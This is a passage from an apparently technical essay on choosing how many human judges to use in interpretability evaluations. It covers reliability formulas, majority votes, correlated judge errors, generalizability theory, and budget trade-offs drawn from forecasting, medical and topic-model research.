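The predictions are close, though slightly low. This test is weaker than it seems, because all the panels come from the same fifteen people and the ICC of an average already has the Spearman-Brown formula built in. Still, it shows that small panels can give a fair idea of how a large one would perform. For validity, *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity* (1990), a paper on clinical research, found that a simple equation predicted very accurately how validity rises with the number of judges averaged.

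Reliability varied widely around the mean for panels of two, with a 95% interval from 0.196 to 0.799, so a researcher who recruited only two of these people could have found almost no reliability or an excellent result. An estimate of $r$ from a small pilot study is therefore a poor basis for choosing the panel size. Even with all fifteen judges, the single-judge ICC of 0.366 had an interval from 0.268 to 0.495. For a reliability of 0.8, the formula gives 7 judges at the central estimate, 11 at the lower end of the interval and 5 at the upper end.

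Improving the task can take less work than adding judges. People inconsistently applied one of the scoring sheet's eight criteria, the effective use of visual information. When Marcoci and colleagues left it out, the ICC for three judges rose from 0.608 to 0.759, nearly as high as the 0.768 for six judges with the full sheet. In the formula, $r$ rose from about 0.34 to 0.51.

A panel's average ratings can also be reliable when its individual judges' ratings are not. In *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance* (Rooney and Clark, 2021), 15 experienced handlers and trainers rated dogs searching vehicles in 16 videos. For overall performance, the ICC was 0.879 for the averaged ratings but 0.325 for a single judge. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from −0.11 to 0.81. As Rooney and Clark recognise, the single-judge ICC is the relevant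 one because the instrument is meant for handlers who rate their dogs alone.

They also suggest, wrongly, that the two figures would be similar if all the judges were equally reliable. The formula already assumes this and still gives 0.88 for fifteen judges with an $r$ of 0.325. The gap comes from averaging, which also makes a fixed threshold easier to pass as the panel grows. Rooney and Clark required a group ICC of 0.7, which fifteen judges can reach with a single-judge reliability of only 0.135.

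A threshold for averaged reliability means almost nothing when the judges are a crowd. In *Using a new video rating tool to crowd-source analysis of behavioural reaction* (Root-Gutteridge, Brown and colleagues, 2021), untrained volunteers rated how strongly dogs reacted to a sound. One set of videos had 153 raters and an averaged ICC of 0.949, which implies a single-judge reliability of about 0.11. With that many raters, a single-judge reliability below 0.03 would be enough to pass the paper's threshold of 0.8. The crowd's average is still useful as a measure of how strong the reaction looked to these volunteers, who were mostly young women at one university.

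Using a rule based on percent agreement, the paper estimates that 17 raters would be enough for that set of videos. The Spearman-Brown formula gives about 33 for a reliability of 0.8. Discarding outlying ratings, some of which came from videos that had failed to play, raised the ICC to 0.995 and would reduce the number needed to about 4. The answer depends heavily on how researchers treat outlying ratings, and they can't tell from the scores alone which low ratings came from technical failures and which from real disagreement.

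In *From Input to Output*, by contrast, the two researchers' plausibility ratings agreed closely, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.841, which is close to a single-judge ICC. If we treat it as $r$, averaging the two researchers' ratings raises the reliability to about 0.91, and one researcher alone would have passed 0.8. When people agree this well on a task, adding a third or fourth judge of the same kind would be a poor use of time.

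### Majority votes

When judges answer yes or no, researchers usually take a majority vote. Suppose each judge gives the wrong answer on 13% of features, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two judges are wrong, which has a probability of $3 \times 0.13^2 \times 0.87$, or 4.4%, or if all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2%. So the panel errs about 4.6% of the time. For an odd number of judges $k$ and an error rate $p$, the general formula is

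$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

It gives 1.8% for five judges and 0.7% for seven.

A second judge doesn't improve the verdicts if a coin toss settles ties. The two judges are both wrong on 1.7% of features and disagree on 22.6%, and the coin toss gets half of those disagreements wrong, so the error rate is still 13%. But researchers can use the disagreements to identify which features need a closer look. The same applies whenever an extra judge makes the total even, so a fourth judge doesn't improve on a vote of three unless the researchers have a better way to settle ties.

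This arithmetic goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied juries. If each juror is right more than half the time and they err independently, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certainly right. But adding jurors makes the verdict worse if each is wrong more than half the time. With an individual error rate of 60%, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%.

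*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, by Grofman, Owen and Feld, reviews later work in this tradition, which treats a group's accuracy as a function of its members' competence, its size and its decision rule. The decision rule usually gets too little thought. If a feature passes only when all three judges say yes, and each judge independently errs 13% of the time in either direction, an uninterpretable feature passes 0.2% of the time, but 34% of interpretable features fail. That trade-off might be sensible for a claim about one important feature, but the rule would be a bad way to estimate what proportion of an autoencoder's features are interpretable.

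### When judges make the same mistakes

Judges' errors are dependent simply because some features are harder than others. Suppose 85% of judges are wrong about one feature in ten, perhaps because its strongest examples are all legal texts although it responds to something else, and 5% are wrong about each of the other nine. The average error rate is still 13%, but a majority of three is now wrong on 10.0% of features and a majority of five on 9.8%, compared with 4.6% and 1.8% for independent errors. Larger panels stay at about 10% because adding judges reduces the majority's errors on the easy features but makes it more likely to be wrong on the misleading ones.

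For averaged scores, the loss has a simple formula. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $c$, the error in the average of $k$ judges has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)c]}{k}$$

The average of $n$ independent judges would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

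$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

| Judges | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

As $k$ grows, $n$ approaches $1/c$. At a correlation of 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985) gave this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, were also surprised by how little an additional expert usually adds when that expert is correlated with the others.

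The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't reveal this problem, because it treats everything the judges have in common as truth. Suppose the truth accounts for 40% of the variance in one judge's scores, errors that all the judges share account for 18%, and errors unique to that judge account for 42%. The correlation between two judges' errors is then 0.18/0.60, or 0.3, and the correlation between their scores is 0.40 + 0.18, or 0.58. A researcher who uses 0.58 as $r$ will calculate a reliability of 0.93 for ten judges. But the truth accounts for only 64% of the variance in the ten judges' average, and that share would rise to only 69% with unlimited judges.

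The 0.93 correctly measures reliability, but it is not evidence of validity. *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky) models a judgement as a combination of the truth, a systematic bias and a random error, so averages approach the truth only if the bias is small.

### Why colleagues may share errors

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) lists the usual reasons experts' opinions resemble each other: they see the same data, use similar methods, have similar training and discuss their views. All of these apply to colleagues in an interpretability lab. They have read the same papers about what features look like, may know which kinds of feature the group found last month, and often hope that the group's method works. If they have all seen many features for legal language, they may all be quick to find another.

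Broomell and Budescu also model how the correlation arises. Each judge forms an opinion by taking a weighted average of the available cues and adding random noise. When judging a feature, the cues might be the words that recur in the examples, the kind of text, and the words that the feature makes more likely. Two judges' opinions are more correlated if they give the cues similar weights, and less correlated if their judgements are noisy. If the weights are identical and each judge's noise has a quarter of the variance of the weighted average, their opinions have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging many such judges removes the noise but not the errors caused by their shared weights.

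Correlation between the cues has a particularly large effect in this model, because it leads judges who rely on different cues to similar answers. Recruiting strangers therefore solves only part of the problem, since an unrepresentative set of examples can mislead everyone who sees it. Giving each judge a different random sample of the feature's examples would make that source of error independent, but the judges would agree less.

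These are good reasons to expect shared errors, but we can't infer from them how large $c$ is in any particular laboratory. To estimate it, researchers need features whose right answer they know, such as the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues checked with a program. They can then test whether judges tend to err on the same features. Agreement between judges is not enough to estimate $c$. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that agreement between the experts did not predict how well the panel performed.

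Choosing judges from different backgrounds should matter more for large panels than for small ones. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* models groups made up of several types of forecaster, where people of the same type have more error in common. In this model, the most accurate type should be the majority in a small group, but the majority in a large group should be the type whose members share the least error, even if they are individually less accurate, because averaging removes the errors they don't share. A team choosing three judges would do best to look for skill, but one choosing twenty should be wary of picking people who all think alike.

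### Research on panel size

Forecasting researchers have studied how many opinions to combine since the 1970s. In 1978 the psychologist Robin Hogarth published a formula for the validity of an average, meaning its correlation with the truth:

$$V = \frac{v\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

Here $v$ is the average validity of a single judge and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' opinions. With the values from the example above, a $v^2$ of 0.40 and a $\rho$ of 0.58, the formula gives ten judges a $V^2$ of 0.64, which matches the example. The formula looks like Clemen and Winkler's, but their $c$ is the correlation between the judges' errors, not their opinions. Using 0.58 for $c$ would make those ten judges equivalent to 1.6 independent judges instead of 2.7.

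The early recommendations seem to conflict. According to *Combining forecasts*, Clemen's (1989) review of more than 200 works, Hogarth recommended consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, with more of them if they differ more. In the same year as Hogarth, Robert Libby and Roger Blashfield reported that the first two or three forecasts produced most of the improvement in accuracy.

Data from the publisher of *Time* magazine help explain the difference. Ashton and Ashton (1985), in *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, asked 13 executives, managers and sales staff to forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell in a year, using real figures from 14 past years in scrambled order. Ashton and Ashton then averaged the forecasts of every group, including all 286 groups of three, and compared the averages with actual sales.

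| People averaged | Average error | Error of the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.52% | 20.24% |
| 2 | 8.89% | 17.46% |
| 3 | 8.23% | 14.92% |
| 5 | 7.69% | 12.61% |
| 8 | 7.38% | 10.40% |
| 13 | 7.19% | 7.19% |

Adding a second person gave 49% of the total improvement from averaging all thirteen, and the first five people gave 85%. Hogarth's formula fits this pattern well. Broomell and Budescu give the average correlation between these forecasters as 0.60. At that correlation, the formula predicts that two people give 46% of the gain in validity and five give 82%. Clemen also reports that a 1986 study by Robert Ashton found Hogarth's model an excellent approximation.

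Libby and Blashfield's answer of two or three judges is fair if the aim is a good result on average, but the right-hand column supports something closer to Hogarth's advice. An unlucky choice of three people had an error of almost 15%, and groups needed eight people before even the worst group was more accurate than the average individual. Most interpretability studies recruit only one panel, and the researchers can't tell whether it was a lucky choice, so part of the reason to use a larger panel is to reduce the risk of a bad one.

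Giving better judges more weight can also help, though less than adding the second person did. Ashton and Ashton weighted the forecasters by an experienced executive's ranking of their expected accuracy, and the error for all thirteen fell from 7.19% to about 5.7%. Weighting them by their rank in the company made the forecasts worse than a simple average. A laboratory that gives its senior researcher the deciding vote might therefore want evidence that this person is its most accurate judge.

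Hospitals and licensing bodies routinely ask colleagues and patients to rate doctors on matters such as communication and professionalism. Al Alawi, Al Ansari and colleagues (2013), in *Multisource feedback to assess pediatric practice*, reviewed six studies of this feedback and concluded that about eight colleagues are enough. Ratings from eight medical colleagues had reliabilities of 0.78 and 0.83 in two of the studies. In one of those two, ratings from eight other co-workers, such as nurses, had a reliability of 0.85. A further study of 577 trainees also arrived at eight raters, but its criterion was a standard error of at most 0.40 points, which suits the question of whether a doctor is clearly above a pass mark.

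Ratings from 25 patients had a reliability of 0.87. Al Alawi and colleagues conclude that about 25 patients are needed to match eight colleagues, but by the formula 14 would be enough to match the eight colleagues' reliability of 0.78. A single patient's rating has a reliability of about 0.21, and a single medical colleague's has a reliability of 0.31 to 0.38. The customary eight judges follow from the colleagues' values and a target of roughly 0.8. If $r$ were 0.2, as in a vague rating task, eight judges would reach a reliability of only 0.67. Three judges would be enough if $r$ were 0.6.

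## Is it better to add judges or to add features?

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of judges needed to score a single feature reliably. But most researchers want an average over many features, such as the proportion of an autoencoder's features that people find interpretable, or the difference between two methods' average scores. A team that can collect 500 ratings could have one judge rate 500 features, have five judges all rate the same 100, or use many other arrangements, some of which give a far more precise average than others.

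### Where the uncertainty comes from

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and 1970s to answer questions like this about tests. To apply it, researchers split the variance in a set of ratings by source, then calculate how uncertain the average rating would be with different numbers of judges and features.

If $K$ judges each rate all $N$ features, every rating is the sum of four parts: the overall average, how far this feature is above or below it, how lenient or strict this judge is, and a remainder. The remainder includes careless slips and the judge's particular reaction to that feature. If the features and the judges are both random samples from larger pools, the variance of the average rating is

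$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance between features, $\sigma_j^2$ the variance between judges and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the remainder. The middle term doesn't contain $N$, so no number of features reduces it.

For example, if a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the variances might be 0.10 for features, 0.02 for judges and 0.08 for the remainder. They add up to 0.20, the variance of yes-or-no answers when about 72% are yes. The single-judge reliability is then 0.10/0.20, or 0.5, and the judges' rates of yes answers have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

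With one judge and 500 features, the variance of the average is 0.0002 + 0.02 + 0.00016, which gives a standard error of about 0.14. With five judges and 100 features, the variance is 0.001 + 0.004 + 0.00016, which gives a standard error of about 0.07. In the one-judge study, 98% of the variance comes from the choice of judge, so rating another 5,000 features would hardly reduce the standard error.

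The five judges could each rate a different 100 features instead of all rating the same ones, so that the study covers 500 features with one rating each. The formula is then $\sigma_f^2/N + \sigma_j^2/K + \sigma_e^2/N$, where $N$ is the total number of features. The table compares the two arrangements for 500 ratings.

| Judges | Features, if every judge rates all of them | Standard error | Features, if the judges divide them up | Standard error |
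|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.143 | 500 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.103 | 500 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.072 | 500 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.064 | 500 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.072 | 500 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.103 | 500 | 0.028 |

When every judge rates every feature, the best number of judges for a total of $B$ ratings is $\sqrt{B\sigma_j^2/\sigma_f^2}$, which is 10 here. With more judges than that, the study covers too few features. When each judge rates different features, adding judges always helps, because it doesn't reduce the number of features the study can cover.

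Adding judges to a study is a separate decision from adding ratings to each feature, and it matters much more for estimating an average over features. If the judges divide up all the features, no feature is rated by two judges, so their agreement can't be estimated. A sensible compromise is to assign most features to one judge each and the rest to several.

The claim determines which terms belong in the formula. A researcher who rates 500 features alone can leave out the judge term, which lowers the standard error to 0.019, but the result then estimates only the share of features that this one researcher would call interpretable. The feature term drops out if the study covers every feature the claim is about, such as all 30 features in one circuit.

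### Comparing two methods

If the same judge rates both methods, the judge's leniency cancels out of the comparison. How easy a feature is to explain cancels in a similar way when both methods explain the same features, because an easy feature helps both. It doesn't cancel when the methods are two autoencoders, because their features are different.

A judge's preference for one method does not cancel out when we compare two methods. Some people like long, detailed explanations and will favour whichever method writes them, even if they don't know which method it is. The formula still applies if we replace the single rating with the difference between a judge's ratings of the two methods' explanations of a feature. The judge term is then the variance of this preference across judges.

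Suppose the differences have a variance of 0.06 between features and a remaining variance of 0.16, which is twice the earlier figure because each difference involves two ratings. The team can collect 500 pairs of ratings. If judges don't vary in their leanings, one judge on 500 features gives a standard error of 0.021 and five judges on the same 100 features give 0.030, so the single judge is better. If the leanings have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the standard errors are 0.054 and 0.038, and the five judges are better. The two designs are equally good at a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so even a small variation in leanings can make a single judge the worse choice, and a study with a single judge can't measure that variation. A leaning that all the judges share is worse still, because it biases the result without adding to the variance.

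Research on machine translation shows how much the assignment of judges can matter. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators rated every system's version of each of 181 documents. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a repeat of a study ranked the systems consistently with every significant difference in the original.

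Giving all the translations of a document to the same translator roughly doubled this probability for English–German, compared with assigning translations without restriction. Giving each translator an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, helped less. That makes sense if judges differ in how they react to particular texts as well as in how strict they are overall. For interpretability studies, this suggests that each judge should rate both methods' explanations of the same feature, not just an equal number from each method.

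Riley and colleagues also compared one rating on each document with two ratings on each of half as many documents. One rating per document gave more stable rankings in both language pairs. We would expect this from the formula, because the systems' ranks depended on average scores, and a second rating of a document took the place of a rating on a new one without adding anyone to the pool of six or seven translators. Riley and colleagues caution that their raters were experts who knew the task well, and that noisier ratings might change the recommendation.

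Adjusting the scores afterwards can partly make up for a poor design. Subtracting each judge's average score and dividing by that judge's standard deviation made rankings clearly more stable when the researchers had not kept translations of the same document together, but usually helped only a little when they had.

### When each label has a right answer

Ratings are more fragile when researchers use them as labels for individual inputs. In *Beyond Top Activations*, a revised version of their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) score an explanation by the correlation between a neuron's activity and the presence of the concept across a whole set of images. A team that uses this score has to choose how many neurons to test, how many images to label for each, and how many judges to ask about each image. Labelling all 50,000 images for one explanation of one neuron would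 cost about $600, and a study of a few thousand neurons could cost about $1 million.

Errors are a serious problem because most concepts are rare. The researchers estimate that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, give the wrong answer about 23% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, and a judge has that same error rate whether or not an image contains the concept. The judge correctly marks 77 of the 100 images that contain it but also wrongly marks 2,277 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about 3% of the marks are right.

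In the first version of the study, Oikarinen and colleagues put the error rate at 13%, based on five neurons with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard". Even at that rate, only 6% of the marks would be right. The later figure of 23% comes from ten neurons, with 600 images each and nine judges per image. An error rate measured on a few concepts is unreliable for others, so a team would do well to measure its own.

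Changing which images the judges see and how the researchers combine their answers is more effective than taking a majority vote. With three judges and a 23% error rate, only 6% of the majority's yes verdicts are right, and a unanimous yes is right only 27% of the time.

The researchers choose images by importance sampling, which means drawing informative images more often and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards. They first use SigLIP, an AI model that scores how well a phrase fits an image, to estimate which images contain the concept. An image's chance of selection is proportional to how far the neuron's activity on it is from average, multiplied by how far its SigLIP score is from average. The images most likely to be chosen are therefore those that strongly activate the neuron and have a high SigLIP score for the concept.

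Importance sampling favors images that are likely to show the concept, which would make the concept seem far more common than it is if every image counted equally. So an image that is ten times as likely to be picked as in a plain random sample gets a tenth of the weight. The researchers also draw 20% of the sample completely at random, so every image has at least a fifth of its ordinary chance of selection and none can get more than five times the ordinary weight. Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

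How much the method helps depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. With 180 images per neuron and no labelling errors, the method cut the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognises almost perfectly. For concepts on which SigLIP does little better than guessing, the error was about 27% with or without the method.

To combine the answers, the researchers use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present, starting from a prior probability, their estimate before seeing any ratings. With a 23% error rate, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, and each no divides them by the same number. From a prior of 5%, three yes answers give a probability of 66%, while two yes answers and a no give 15%. A majority vote would treat both as a yes. The researchers can also replace the flat 5% with SigLIP's guess for each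 image. This method reduced the ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3.

Together, the two techniques cut the cost about 40-fold. The final study tested five explanation methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers, with 180 images per neuron and three judges per image, and cost $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000. The researchers chose three judges after using the data from the ten neurons to find which split of their budget gave the smallest error. The best number of judges per image increased with the budget. In the first version, with the lower error estimate and a third of the money, they had chosen two judges and 90 images.

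Linear Explanations, a method meant to describe a neuron's whole range of activity, had the highest average correlation, though it was only about 0.2. The size of its lead depends heavily on the prior. For one of the classifiers, it scored 0.245 against the runner-up's 0.157 with a SigLIP prior, and 0.102 against 0.093 with a flat 5% prior. Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its explanations, so a SigLIP prior may favour it. More human judges would reduce any such bias, because the prior matters less when there are more ratings.

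The number of neurons also limits what the study can show. The researchers tested the differences between methods as if each had explained a separate sample of neurons, although all five explained the same ones. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, because some neurons are harder to explain than others whatever the method.

Better judges are another way to reduce noise. Agreement in the final study was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19 for one classifier and 0.27 for the other. On the ten test neurons, the crowd workers had a kappa of 0.40, and three of the researchers had 0.77 when they rated a smaller set of images.

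### When opinions differ

Three judges per image looks far too few compared with the results of Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*. They studied how many human ratings are needed to show that one AI model matches people's judgements better than another. They found that 5 to 10 ratings per item are not enough for many common measures. With 1,000 items and average absolute error as the measure, they needed at least 25 ratings per item.

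No existing dataset was large enough to test this directly, so the study fitted statistical distributions to seven real datasets, including ratings of how toxic or offensive online posts are. It then simulated people's ratings and the responses of two models. Model A's responses had the same distribution as the human ratings, and model B's were slightly distorted, so a good design should detect that A is better. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item often worked better than spreading them over more items.

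The choice of measure explains much of this. The average absolute error is the size of the gap between the average human rating and the model's average response for each item, averaged over all items. Gaps in both directions count as positive, so noise increases the average instead of canceling out. Suppose ratings from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 20 for each item, the models' responses vary just as much, and model B is 5 points too high on every item.

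| Ratings and responses per item | Model A's average error | Model B's average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 2.8 |

With one rating per item, almost all of the error is noise and the gap is tiny. Adding items would give a more precise estimate of the gap, but adding ratings per item makes the gap larger.

Homan and colleagues found the opposite for a measure that counts only the items on which each model comes closer to the human average. Adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. They suggest that small changes in the scores often don't change which model wins an item, so extra ratings add less.

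Their simulations leave out the judge term by treating each rating as if it came from a new person. That suits a huge crowd where nobody rates more than one item, but judges in interpretability studies usually rate dozens of features. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling real people along with their ratings. In one of their datasets, 123 people each rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In another, people rated more than 100,000 social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20.

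Keeping track of the judges raised the number of ratings needed. When the researchers ignored who had rated each comment, 500 ratings were enough to find a significant difference in accuracy between a good model and one with 30% of its responses altered at random, but they needed 2,500 when they kept each judge's batch together. These figures are rough because they tried only nine sample sizes, but generalizability theory predicts the increase, since a harsh judge affects every comment in the batch.

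The best number of judges per item varied greatly. For the analyses that kept track of judges, the table shows the smallest budget that produced a significant result and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget.

| Measure | Conversations: total ratings | Ratings per conversation | Comments: total ratings | Ratings per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the most common label | 5,000 | 40 | 2,500 | 1 |
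| Average absolute error | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Share of items on which the better model wins | 1,000 | 100 | 2,500 | 4 |

Pandita and colleagues also summarise their earlier paper, *Forest vs Tree*, which examined how to divide a fixed budget of ratings between items and ratings per item in five datasets where people choose between categories. There too, adding ratings per item made comparisons more reliable than adding items did. A total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough to capture the full range of people's responses, provided each item had more than ten ratings.

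These studies probably understate the value of extra items for interpretability research. They make one model worse in much the same way on every item, so ten conversations with 100 ratings each can be enough to detect the difference. Real explanation methods do well on some features and badly on others, so ten features would be a poor basis for choosing between them, however many people rated each one.

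Researchers disagree about how many ratings each item needs mostly because they use the ratings for different purposes. Whether an image contains a lizard usually has one right answer, so repeated ratings serve to remove errors, and once the label is probably right, the money is better spent on another image. Whether a comment is offensive depends on the reader, so if 60% of people find it offensive, researchers want to measure that percentage. Three judges are too few to distinguish 60% from 80%, because the standard error of a proportion near 60% is 28 percentage points with three judges, compared with 10 with 25 and 5 with 100.

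Some interpretability tasks, such as marking which texts contain legal language or predicting which text activates a feature, are close to the lizard example. Rating from 1 to 4 how coherent a set of images looks is closer to the offensive comment. Even for coherence ratings, a study that reports only the average across an autoencoder's features doesn't need many ratings for each feature. It needs many judges in total, who can divide the features among them. Dozens of ratings per feature are worthwhile when the researchers want to know how opinion is split on individual features, for instance to test whether a language model's ratings match people's.

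### From a pilot study to a plan

Suppose two methods produce explanations for the same autoencoder, and a team wants to know which method's explanations computer science students find more accurate. The students will rate explanations from 0 to 100, and the team decides it needs to detect a difference of 5 points.

For the pilot, six students each rate both explanations of the same 30 features, in random order and without knowing which method wrote which. The team subtracts one rating from the other for every student and feature, which gives 180 differences. It then calculates the same mean squares as for an intraclass correlation. Suppose BMS, for features, is 2,400, JMS, for judges, is 1,200, and EMS, for what is left over, is 600. The variances follow directly:

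$$\sigma_e^2 = EMS = 600$$

$$\sigma_f^2 = \frac{BMS - EMS}{K} = \frac{1800}{6} = 300$$

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{JMS - EMS}{N} = \frac{600}{30} = 20$$

The students' leanings towards one method therefore have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points.

For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the standard error can be at most 5/(1.96 + 0.84), or 1.79 points, which corresponds to a variance of about 3.19. The team puts its three variances into the formula and solves for the number of features.

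| Judges | Features, if every judge rates all of them | Pairs of ratings | Features, if the judges divide them up | Pairs of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No number is enough | | No number is enough | |
| 8 | 550 | 4,400 | 1,310 | 1,310 |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 760 | 760 |
| 15 | 180 | 2,800 | 490 | 490 |
| 20 | 150 | 3,000 | 410 | 410 |

Six judges can't reach the target because 20/6 is 3.33, which is already too high. With three judges, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would be about 7 points, even with unlimited features. With ten judges, dividing the features among them takes a quarter as many ratings as having every judge rate every feature.

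The variance estimate of 20 is the least certain number in this calculation because it comes from only six people. Its 95% interval runs from zero to roughly 220. A cautious team might therefore plan for a variance of 40, which would require 20 judges and 760 features, or 38 features each. This plan needs the same number of ratings as the ten-judge plan, so the only extra work is recruiting and training ten more people. If the variance turned out to be 100, this design could still detect a difference of about 7 points.

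The team also needs two judges for some features so that it can estimate agreement. If each judge rates six more features from another judge's share, 120 features have two judges, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. Each judge then rates 44 features, or 88 explanations, which would take about an hour and a half at a minute per explanation.

The analysis also has to account for the choice of judges. An ordinary t-test on all 760 differences would treat them as independent. With a judge variance of 40, it would give a standard error of about 1.1 points, when the true figure is about 1.8. A simple remedy is to leave out the shared second ratings, calculate each judge's average difference between the two methods, and run the t-test on those 20 averages.

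## Do judges who take a test give firmer evidence than judges who give opinions?

The students in the plan above give opinions. Their ratings show how much they disagree, but not how often they are wrong, because nobody knows the correct rating of an explanation. If judges instead take a test in which they choose which of two texts activates a feature, researchers can check the answers against the model's activity and count the mistakes. They also know that a judge who guesses will be right half the time.

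*Automatic Evaluation of Local Topic Quality* (2019) gives another reason to prefer tests. When quality is subjective, people who rate it directly may often disagree, so it can be better to give them a task they can do well only if the quality is high.

### Allowing for guesses

Suppose a proportion $s$ of the judges know the answer and the rest guess, with a probability $g$ of guessing correctly. The proportion of right answers is then

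$$p = s + (1-s)g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

The same score therefore means different things in tests with different numbers of options. If 80% of the answers are right, about 60% of the judges knew the answer when there were two options, and about 76% knew it when there were six. These estimates are rough, because judges can half-know an answer and a misleading question can push the score below chance.

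Guessing also makes the estimate less precise. If $k$ judges answer once each, the standard error of $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/k}$, and the standard error of $s$ is that of $p$ divided by $1-g$. With two options, $g = 1/2$, so the standard error of $s$ is twice that of $p$.

With a small panel, it is hard to show even that judges do better than chance. The table shows how many judges must be right for the result to have less than a 5% chance of happening if everyone guessed.

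| Judges, one answer each | Right answers needed, two options | Right answers needed, six options |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not possible | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 15 | 12 | 6 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 |

Three people who each guess once between two options will all be right 12.5% of the time, so a perfect score from three judges proves little. If each of them answers ten different questions about the feature, the 30 answers may be enough to show that these three people can do the task. They would still be a poor basis for a claim about people in general.

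### The odd-one-out task

Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test for SAE features comes from research on topic models, programs that find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Like features, topics come without names, and a person has to work out what each one is about.

In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues asked people to find an intruder among six words. Five were the most probable words in a topic. The sixth had a low probability in that topic but a high one in another, so that it wouldn't stand out merely because it was rare. Eight Mechanical Turk workers answered each question.

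The study compared three kinds of topic model. The kind that usually best predicted the words in unseen documents did worst with human judges. Researchers had been choosing between models by this predictive accuracy while presenting the topics as meaningful themes.

One topic's five words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" instead of the planted intruder, so they agreed almost perfectly but scored close to zero. The low score is fair because "taxis" doesn't fit the topic. A wrong answer in this task can come from a flaw in the topic rather than a mistake by the judge. To measure the judges' mistakes, researchers also need some questions that any attentive person would get right.

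### Why eight judges were too few

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, used a simulation to work out how many judges such a comparison needs. In the simulation, two topic models have 50 topics each, and every topic is either coherent or incoherent. Judges find the intruder 85% of the time in a coherent topic, a figure based roughly on Chang and colleagues' data, and one time in six in an incoherent topic. One model has four fewer coherent topics than the other. The researchers wanted a 90% chance of detecting this difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

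They concluded from simulations that the odd-one-out task needs 25 judges per topic and that ratings on a three-point scale need 15. They set 15 as the minimum for both tasks. By this standard, Chang and colleagues' eight judges were too few.

Four topics out of 50 is 8%, and judges find the intruder 68 percentage points more often in one kind of topic than in the other, so the models' average scores differ by only about 5.5 points. By a normal approximation, the chance of detecting that difference is about 45% with eight judges, 74% with 15 and 93% with 25. Ratings need fewer judges in the simulation because a three-point rating carries somewhat more information than a right or wrong answer.

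These numbers depend heavily on treating four topics as the smallest difference worth detecting. Detecting a difference of eight would take roughly a quarter as many judges. The simulation also fixes the number of coherent topics, so it leaves out chance variation in which topics a model produces. If every topic has an even chance of being coherent, the difference between two equally good models with 50 topics each has a standard deviation of five topics. So although 25 judges are enough to show that one set of 50 topics is more coherent than another, a four-topic lead is almost no evidence of which model would do better on other documents.

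### Different tasks can have different winners

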